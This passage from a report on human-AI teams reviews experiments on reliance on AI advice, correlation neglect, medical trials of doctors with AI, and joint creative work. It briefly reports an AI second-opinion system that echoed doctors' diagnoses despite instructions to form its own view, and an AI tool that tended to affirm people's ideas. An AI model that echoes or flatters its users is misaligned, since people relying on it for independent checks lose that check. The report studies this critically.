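Prompted people resisted more of the bad advice, but they also seem to have rejected more of the good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Both groups did much worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Among people who saw the advice immediately, over-reliance lowered overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because they were right on only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong, compared with 49% for people without AI. Under-reliance, or failing to pick the right ingredient when the AI had suggested it, lowered accuracy by about 21 points. It was therefore the bigger problem, although the researchers had designed the prompts to reduce over-reliance.

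Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface based on users' preferences might choose the riskier one. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the prompts helped people who scored high on enjoyment of effortful thinking more than those who scored low. On the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, prompts raised high scorers' success on meals the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Low scorers' success rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

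### Learning where an AI fails

Instead of examining every suggestion, people can learn which kinds of case an AI gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied how people acquire this knowledge and how an update to the AI can make it obsolete. In their online game, players decide whether boxes are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player who accepts correct advice earns 4 cents, and one who accepts wrong advice loses 16. A player can also have the right answer worked out without Marvin, which earns nothing. Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice also earns nothing on average:

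0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0

But Marvin's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it is wrong about blue squares and right about everything else. A player who has noticed this can accept its advice on every box except blue squares, earning 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per box on average.

Halfway through 150 rounds, some players got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. When the update only removed old mistakes, players' scores improved. When it introduced new kinds of mistake, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose the new Marvin is always right about blue squares but wrong about 15% of boxes, all of a kind that the player has learned to trust. A player who sticks to the old rule now earns

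0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box

The player would recover after learning the new pattern, but in medicine the mistakes made in the meantime could be serious. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital, and who has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes mistakes about elderly patients. Unless somebody tells the doctor, she may make worse decisions about them than before.

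Ordinary retraining doesn't prevent this. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The extra data made the models more accurate overall, but in the worst example, the new model was right on only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during retraining for mistakes on cases that the old model got right. A modest penalty lowers overall accuracy only slightly, but a heavy one can lower it a lot.

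People can also get direct training in an AI's strengths and weaknesses. MIT News describes a method in which a person answers an example question or lets the AI answer it, then sees two related examples with the words that influenced the AI highlighted. The person writes down a rule, such as "This AI is not good at predicting flowers," to consult later. According to MIT's health sciences programme, HST, only half of the people who trained this way formed an accurate picture of the AI, and those people were right just 63% of the time. Hussein Mozannar, one of the researchers, said people did not always follow their own rules.

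Some people may start out better at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann scored people's messages to language models for signs that the writer was thinking about what the model knew. People with higher scores did better with the AI, though they were no better at solving problems alone. This suggests that employers can't identify the best AI users simply by looking for the best unaided workers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

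Someone who knows how accurate an AI is can still misuse its advice if she doesn't realise how much of its evidence she already has. If she and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, she may feel more certain without learning anything new. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Amine Bennouna, who has studied it in human-AI teams, compares such an AI to an "echo chamber" in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

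Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when it does harm to ignore the overlap between a person's information and the AI's. In their model, the person and the AI each have a set of equally informative clues. A person who neglects the overlap adds up her own clues, then adds the AI's clues multiplied by her trust in it, β, where β = 1 is full trust. She therefore counts each shared clue 1 + β times.

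Suppose the person has 10 clues and the AI has 5, and 4 of the AI's clues are among hers. How accurate she is depends on the weight she gives to each clue, through the quantity

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This is the number of clues her decision effectively uses. With full trust, she gives the 4 shared clues a weight of 2 and the other 7 a weight of 1, so the number is 15² ÷ 23, or about 9.8.

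| How she uses the AI | Weight on 4 shared clues | Weight on her 6 other clues | Weight on the AI's 1 new clue | Effective clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Full trust (β = 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Half trust (β = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| Counts every clue once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

If she fully trusts the AI, she does slightly worse than she would alone, because counting the shared clues twice hurts her more than the AI's one new clue helps. If she half trusts it, she does slightly better than alone, because her distrust reduces the double-counting, though it doesn't eliminate it. Counting every clue once would be best, but she may not be able to tell which clues the AI used.

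Write λ for the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Kong and colleagues prove that advice makes a person who completely neglects the overlap less accurate when

AI's clues ÷ person's clues < (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

In the example λ is 0.8, so with full trust the right-hand side is 0.6, and any AI with fewer than 6 clues does harm. With half trust it falls to 0.2, and only an AI with fewer than 2 clues does harm. But when the AI is strong, a person who distrusts it makes too little use of good evidence, and the AI alone overtakes the team sooner.

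A better AI can make the team worse. If the AI has only clues that the person already has, improving it from 1 clue to 3 reduces her effective clues from 9.3 to 8.9, because she counts more evidence twice. But the formula implies that a fully trusting person never falls below eight-ninths of the clues she would use alone. If she is 75% accurate alone, she will be at least about 74% accurate with the AI. Whenever she would do better without the AI, the team still does better than the AI alone. The team therefore can't do worse than both of its members, although MIT's announcement of the study suggests that it can.

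Kong and colleagues then estimated people's trust from the experiment with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B that Riedl and Weidmann had also analysed. They used 2,199 cases in which someone had answered alone before seeing the AI's response. People gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double-counting would have harmed people only if the overlap had been above 86%, and it was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Kong and colleagues could also rule out that people ignored the overlap completely, but they could not determine how much of it people took into account.

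So these people trusted the AI too little, and the distrust that the theory describes as protective did not help them. With GPT-4o, they followed the model in 70% of disagreements and were 85.1% accurate. A simulated rule that weighed each person's confidence against the model's record followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and was 87.7% accurate. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people's own choices. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the weaker model's reasoning and reject it when it was poor, whereas the rule used only the two confidence figures.

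Whether the GPT-4o teams were complementary depends on how one measures the AI alone. Kong and colleagues put GPT-4o's accuracy at 88.4%, above the team's, while Riedl and Weidmann put it at 71%, below the team's. Kong and colleagues included only cases in which the model recommended a definite answer, which probably explains part of the difference.

The radiologists whom Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied showed both distrust and correlation neglect. When the two occur together, correcting only the distrust could make the double-counting worse. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher who has found the same bias suggests either training people to combine probabilities better or designing AI tools with human users in mind. Kong and colleagues propose a design of this kind, in which the AI is trained on what its users tend to miss. In their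 model, this makes the team more accurate even if the AI itself doesn't improve.

### An advised team that beat both its members

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* reports a clear success for AI advice. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for three fashion products. They were scored on profit as a fraction of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with no stock left over. Everyone could see a standard ordering formula's recommendation. In the team condition, people also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons before placing the order themselves.

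| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

The team scored 0.534, while the better baseline for each product averaged 0.484. The gain of 0.05 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

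Conditions favoured the team because the person and the model were about equally good, and players could learn from seeing what had sold after every order. Players also caught some of the model's mistakes. For one product, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way. The model sometimes failed to detect this, and players ordered more than it recommended. For a blazer, players ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The model was often good at this kind of reasoning too, but it didn't always make the same mistakes as the players.

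People added this value only when they made the decisions themselves. When the model placed the orders and people could only give it written guidance every four rounds, the score was no better than the model's score alone. The researchers caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change that result.

Teams can score higher on average than either people or the model alone, even if no individual does better than the better of the two. This could happen, for example, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers compared whole groups rather than individuals. Suppose that 70% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of their own judgment and the model's, but only 40% score 0.5 or less as part of a team. Then at least 30% of people must have gained from the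 collaboration. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or it would have done alone.

The average gain over each player's better option was clear for only one of the three products. For the blazer, it was slightly but not significantly negative. The model alone had done especially well on the blazer, scoring at least as high as about 70% of the people who played that product without the model.

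## What has medicine learned from pairing doctors with AI?

A rule of thumb in medical informatics is that a person with a computer will outperform either one alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this the field's fundamental theorem, and points out that it has been contradicted by trials in which language models alone outperformed doctors who had access to the same models. Doctors have done better in other trials, and the results seem to depend a lot on how the researchers had the doctor and the AI work together.

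### Doctors with a chatbot

Much of this argument rests on a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long out of date, as well as their usual references, while the other half had only the references. For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who had written which answer.

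The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Of the 19 marks available for each case, 12 were for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. Language models are good at writing thorough lists, so GPT-4's lead over the doctors in marks may overstate its lead in diagnostic skill.

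The doctors used the chatbot, according to the surviving transcripts, so the result can't be explained by doctors ignoring it. Goh and colleagues suspected that differences in prompting were responsible. They had refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote whatever they liked. They also warned against reading the trial as a case for unsupervised AI diagnosis, because people had already interviewed and examined the patients and chosen which facts went into the summaries.

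Treatment choices are less likely than diagnoses to have a single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, the right response might be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, or repeated scans for one who does not have long to live. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group tested 92 doctors on five cases of this kind, revealing the information in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

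The assisted doctors roughly matched the AI this time, but the study had only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, and the doctors' true score could have been from 9 points below the AI's to 7 points above it. GPT-4 was also much further from a perfect score than it had been on diagnosis, which may have left the doctors more to add.

Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers, which tended to earn more marks. After the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The marking scheme didn't penalise wrong answers, but a separate rating of potential harm found little difference between the groups. About 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have caused severe harm.

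### Comparing two opinions

In both trials, the doctors decided how to use the chatbot. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 trial's cases and marking scheme but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. Of the 70 doctors, 43 answered each case using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system to get the AI's opinion. The other 27 saw the AI's opinion before answering.

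Once the system had both opinions, it could produce a synthesis, which was a table showing whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence. For example, a doctor might list pneumonia and heart failure for a breathless patient, while the AI lists heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. The table would list heart failure as proposed by both, and might note that the patient's normal temperature counts against pneumonia. The doctor could question the AI about any of this before submitting a final answer.

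The doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when the AI's opinion came second, and 85% when it came first. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, or 90% according to the paper's abstract. Its score did not differ significantly from either team's.

| Task and arrangement | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, doctors use a chatbot as they like | 74 | 92 | 76 |
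| Treatment decisions, doctors use a chatbot as they like | 35.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 |
| Diagnosis, AI gives a second opinion | 75 | 87 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, AI gives the first opinion | 75 | 87 | 85 |

All figures are percentages of the available marks (medians in the top row, averages in the rest). Every arrangement that clearly improved the doctors' scores brought them close to the AI's, but none was complementary.

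Some scores fell even though the average rose. Among doctors who got the AI's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues argue that a hospital would need to know how serious the declines are before deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

They credit the improvement over 2024 to the design, since the doctors' unaided score and the AI's own score had hardly changed. This is plausible, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot, and their doctors had more experience with AI than the earlier doctors. An organiser also showed them how to paste in the whole case, so the AI normally had all the facts. It is even less clear that the synthesis itself caused the improvement, because it was optional for the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, and they did at least as well as those who were meant to get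 it every time.

The AI's opinion was not always independent of the doctor's, either. The system had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers while forming its own view. But in a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them beforehand, and 3% when it had not. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to catch her mistakes. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answers.

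### Chest X-rays

Radiologists have used AI for longer than most doctors, but they don't always benefit from it. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI did not have that history, so the radiologists had useful information to add, which is a good starting point for complementarity. The researchers measured accuracy by how reliably a reader ranks an abnormal image above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' judgments would have scored 0.88.

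The radiologists did move towards the AI's predictions. This helped when the AI was very confident, but it made them less accurate when the AI was unsure, perhaps because an uncertain prediction made them less sure of a correct judgment. Lack of preparation probably doesn't explain this, because they had seen the AI's results on fifty example patients and had to pass a comprehension test.

One caution is that "accurate" here means agreeing with the average opinion of five experienced specialists. Those specialists also had the clinical history, which may have inflated the history's apparent value. Another is that the AI was an academic model from 2019.

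### Sorting mammograms

The largest trial of doctors with AI had a much better result. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this routine or AI-supported screening. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

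This is a form of routing, but the AI set only how much human attention each mammogram received, and at least one radiologist read every one. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% for usual screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The same trial's interim results, mentioned earlier, showed a 44% cut in reading work.

The percentages depend on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the number of cancers caught at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers numbered 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The share caught at screening is therefore

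with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

Screening with AI caught 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some were presumably early cancers that a later screening would have found when they were larger and harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Encouragingly, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the group screened with AI had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes.

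The trial had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether the team was complementary. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of marking them. But on the evidence so far, the new arrangement is better than having two radiologists read every scan, which is mainly what a health service that already pays for two readers needs to know.

Other screening programmes could use AI as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This approach did better than the conventional routine. It keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI, but it doesn't reduce the number of mammograms they have to read.

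The AI could also take the place of one radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are low partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader reduced reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers detected by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. They had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones, a problem that a simulation on old scans could not have revealed.

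AI has also helped doctors during colonoscopies, where software marks possible growths on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the gain came from small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests on the 2024 GPT-4 trial alone, and Everett and colleagues' results count against it. AI also didn't help with the chest X-rays, even though reading them is a fairly narrow task. The form of the advice may also matter. In the mammography and colonoscopy trials, the AI marked a place the doctor could inspect, while the radiologists reading chest X-rays got only a probability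 for each condition, which is much harder to check.

### Should doctors supervise a better AI?

In an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect that doctors' corrections to a superior AI will make its performance worse overall.

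Two of the four have a financial stake in the answer. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes Curai as an AI clinic company. These ties don't make their argument wrong, but they are a reason to check how they chose their evidence.

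Much of the evidence compares AI with doctors working alone. In 159 simulated consultations, specialists rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, though the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

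To support the claim about supervision, Emanuel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found no advantage for doctors with AI over AI alone, and the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors using it. They add that experts are especially prone to override algorithms and that doctors may lose skill as they rely on AI.

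That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it disappeared when Everett and colleagues changed how the doctors and the AI worked together. A doctor working with a more accurate AI therefore need not do much worse than the AI alone. But the doctors in that trial spent more than ten minutes on each case without measurably improving on the AI, so the trial gives little evidence that supervision makes a strong AI more accurate.

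epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. It may seem inconsistent to do this while relying on GPT-4's score, but there is some logic to it. If an old model beat doctors, a new one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure reveals little about its successors. They also make an exception for radiology, where they think AI has not reliably beaten doctors and the two work best together.

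The physician Sumant Ranji objects to what the studies measured. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* presents his argument that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, don't always make patients healthier. Many of the studies in the essay score steps of this kind, often with simulated patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Because the AI was assisting clinicians, the trial is no more evidence against AI alone than against teams. The mammography trial is closer to what Ranji wants because it followed real patients for two years, but it did not test AI alone.

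In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the complaint about simulated patients by citing a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than a written case, though the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the study compared recommendations rather than how the patients fared.

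Robert Wachter, the doctor who published Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, accepts that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions once somebody has assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to assemble the facts itself. He disagrees with them about everything else doctors do for patients, which he thinks patients will continue to value. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the value of this other work would have to outweigh the harm from doctors' mistakes, including wrong diagnoses in about 12 million cases a year.

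The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and so has a stake in the outcome, takes a firmer position than Wachter. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that doctors have to stay in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. An AMA framework released that month lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a doctor's lasting duties. Whyte also criticised the evidence, saying that some of the cited studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report.

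A test of diagnosis leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as comforting a patient or explaining a choice. Doctors don't need the last word on the diagnosis to do that work, so a hospital could keep them for it and still let an AI diagnose alone. Parsons and Rodman, two physicians who worked on the 2024 GPT-4 trial, make a better argument for keeping doctors in charge of treatment. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that somebody still has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of treatment and answer for the result, and that no gain in accuracy would let an AI do this.

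By October the AMA had published another framework, for AI agents. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, describes its central principle, which seems to leave room for some AI to gain clinical authority. An AI that screens people with diabetes for eye damage is already a narrow precedent. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez describes, it caught 87.2% of cases, correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, and met the US regulator's targets without a specialist checking its results.

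## What happens when people and AI agents produce work together?

When people and AI make something together, the team can do better on one measure and worse on another, and it may not be obvious which measure matters. Unlike a diagnosis, which graders can mark right or wrong, an advertisement may have a good headline and a dull picture. In the meta-analysis described earlier, teams compared best with their stronger member on creative tasks. But several of the best-known experiments on joint production never had the AI work alone, so they can show at most uplift, meaning that people do better with AI than without it.

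### One person with AI, or two people without

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether an AI could stand in for a colleague at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day in mid-2024 working on a real need of their own business unit, such as a new product or packaging. They wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts who didn't know who had written each proposal scored it from 1 to 10.

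| Who wrote the proposal | Quality gain over one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top 10% | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% | 381 |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

The gains are in standard deviations, and +0.37 is roughly a 10% improvement. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI clearly helped people who worked alone, but the smaller gain for pairs (0.15) could be due to chance. Once people had AI, adding a second person doubled the labour but raised average quality by only 0.02. The best argument for keeping the pair is that pairs with AI wrote the largest share of top proposals, though they were clearly ahead only of people working alone without AI.

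Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and the length itself may have impressed the experts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that longer proposals didn't score higher among people without AI. That only partly answers the concern, because few of those proposals can have been nearly as long as the ones written with AI. They have better evidence in the five initial ideas, which were already of higher quality with AI before anyone had developed one into a full proposal.

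People with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas, though. They picked the best of their five about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that this is because an AI tends to affirm what people say, while a colleague objects. People may also find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully come up with. The chosen ideas were still better with AI, because the whole set was. A company might do best to generate ideas with AI and then have two people choose without it, but the experiment didn't test that.

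AI also changed the kind of proposal people wrote. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed marketable ones, but with it the difference disappeared. Among people who did not regularly develop new products, working with AI raised quality by 0.32, while working in pairs without AI raised it by only 0.02. Dell’Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can substitute for a more experienced colleague. I would be a little careful with that

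 conclusion, because people working alone without AI scored about the same whether or not product development was a regular part of their job.

Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose 0.64 standard deviations more in pairs with AI than in people working alone without it. The difference was 0.46 for individuals with AI and 0.27 for pairs without it. Anxiety, frustration and distress also fell more with AI. But these ratings cover a single day, and participants had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have been disappointed. The AI users weren't more confident, and were 9 percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top 10%.

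In many of the proposals, the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences, so it would be useful to know how GPT-4 would have scored with only the company's brief. *The Cybernetic Teammate* did not test AI alone. It shows that individuals did better with AI than without it, but not whether a person working with AI does better than AI alone. Procter & Gamble has given money to the researchers' institute at Harvard, though the researchers say they kept full independence.

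### An agent in the shared workspace

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that could work on the product itself, unlike the AI at Procter & Gamble, which only answered prompts. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. An agent built on GPT-4o worked with 1,258 of them, and the other 976 worked with another person. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to act. The agent could see the workspace, send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was an AI, but 94.5% of those working with one had guessed.

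The participants made 11,024 ads, and those working with an agent made 50% more each than those in human pairs. This works out to about 5.8 ads per person with an agent and 3.8 per person in a human pair. A human pair therefore made about 7.6 ads together, still more than one person with an agent. The agent replaced part of a second person's output, presumably at a much lower cost.

Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the text of ads made by two people, but the images 0.14 points lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. Ju and Aral suggest that the model was good at writing but poor at judging which pictures would appeal to people, while two people could discuss a picture until both liked it.

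They then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, which showed them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or how long people read the report. Ads with better text did get more clicks, and Ju and Aral use this to estimate that the agent's better writing raised clicks by about 1%. That is one or two extra clicks per 100,000 showings, on top of an average of 140. The estimate also relies on a correlation between text ratings and clicks. The direct comparison is less encouraging, since the human-AI ads could have received anything from about 6% fewer clicks to 4% more.

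People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people working with another person, but made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. A typical message to the agent asked it to generate an image of a professional-looking person at a desk, while human partners apologised for getting coffee and discussed whether blue or green would look better. The agent wrote 58% of the text in its teams. Ju and Aral call this a 17% increase in delegation over the 50% in human pairs, but two partners' shares always average 50%, however they divide the work.

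In human pairs, people who sent a larger share of social and emotional messages made more ads. When people worked with an AI agent, a larger share of messages about the task was associated with higher ratings for both text and images. Ju and Aral argue that teams that focus their messages on the task can overcome the AI's weakness with pictures. This seems too strong, because their estimates imply that going from no task messages to only task messages would be associated with just half an ad more per person and about a quarter of a point on image quality. The association may also exist because people who give clear instructions are better at making ads.

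Neither the people nor the agent worked alone in the experiment, so it can't show uplift or complementarity, only how an AI partner compares with a human one.

### Better items, less variety

Ads that people made with the agent were also more alike. To measure this, Ju and Aral converted each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far each ad was from the average for its kind of team. Ads from human-AI teams were about a third closer to their average than ads from all-human teams were to theirs. Ads were more typical when people left more of the writing to the agent.

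A smaller experiment at Penn State found a similar loss of variety in brainstorming. Two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, discussed it in an interview with McAuliffe (2026) in *Q&A*. The experiment compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot. Partners took turns suggesting unusual uses for common objects, such as a brick, and writing a story. The human-AI pairs produced about 12 uses per object, and the human pairs produced about 10. The human-AI ideas seemed more original at first, but the AI's suggestions were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

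The human pairs' ideas were more varied than those of the human-chatbot pairs, and the gap widened as they continued. It remained even when the researchers counted only each participant's own ideas. So besides adding predictable suggestions, the chatbot may have made people's own ideas less varied, perhaps because, as Lai suggests, they were less engaged. The university's summary that human pairs were "more creative" refers mainly to this variety. Beaty and Lai mention no condition in which people or the AI worked alone, so this study too compares only human and AI partners.

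Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that at Procter & Gamble, AI barely changed the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst idea. They conclude that AI did not make ideas more uniform, but a participant's ideas can vary in quality and still be the same ones everyone else proposed. They also found that with AI, researchers and commercial staff stopped proposing different kinds of solution, which could count as a loss of variety.

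A loss of variety can hurt a group even when AI improves every member's work. Suppose a company asks ten people for one product idea each and needs only one success. Without AI, each idea has a 10% chance of succeeding, and all ten are different. With AI, each has a 15% chance, but the ten people come up with only three different ideas between them. If different ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

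without AI: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 65%

with AI: 1 − 0.85³ = 39%

Each person has a better idea than before, but the company is much less likely to find a successful one. If the AI group had seven different ideas, it would be slightly ahead, with a 68% chance. An evaluator who scored the ideas one at a time would miss the drop in the company's chances.

Variety matters less when one good answer is enough, as with a routine report. For work that needs variety, Ju and Aral suggest that people brainstorm without AI first, then use it to carry out their ideas. This is similar to having a doctor and an AI judge a case separately before comparing their answers.

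### Agents that can do the whole job

When an agent can finish a task by itself, researchers can use its results as an AI-alone baseline. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 professionals with four agent systems on 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a company's web page. Three people and all four agents attempted each task, working separately.

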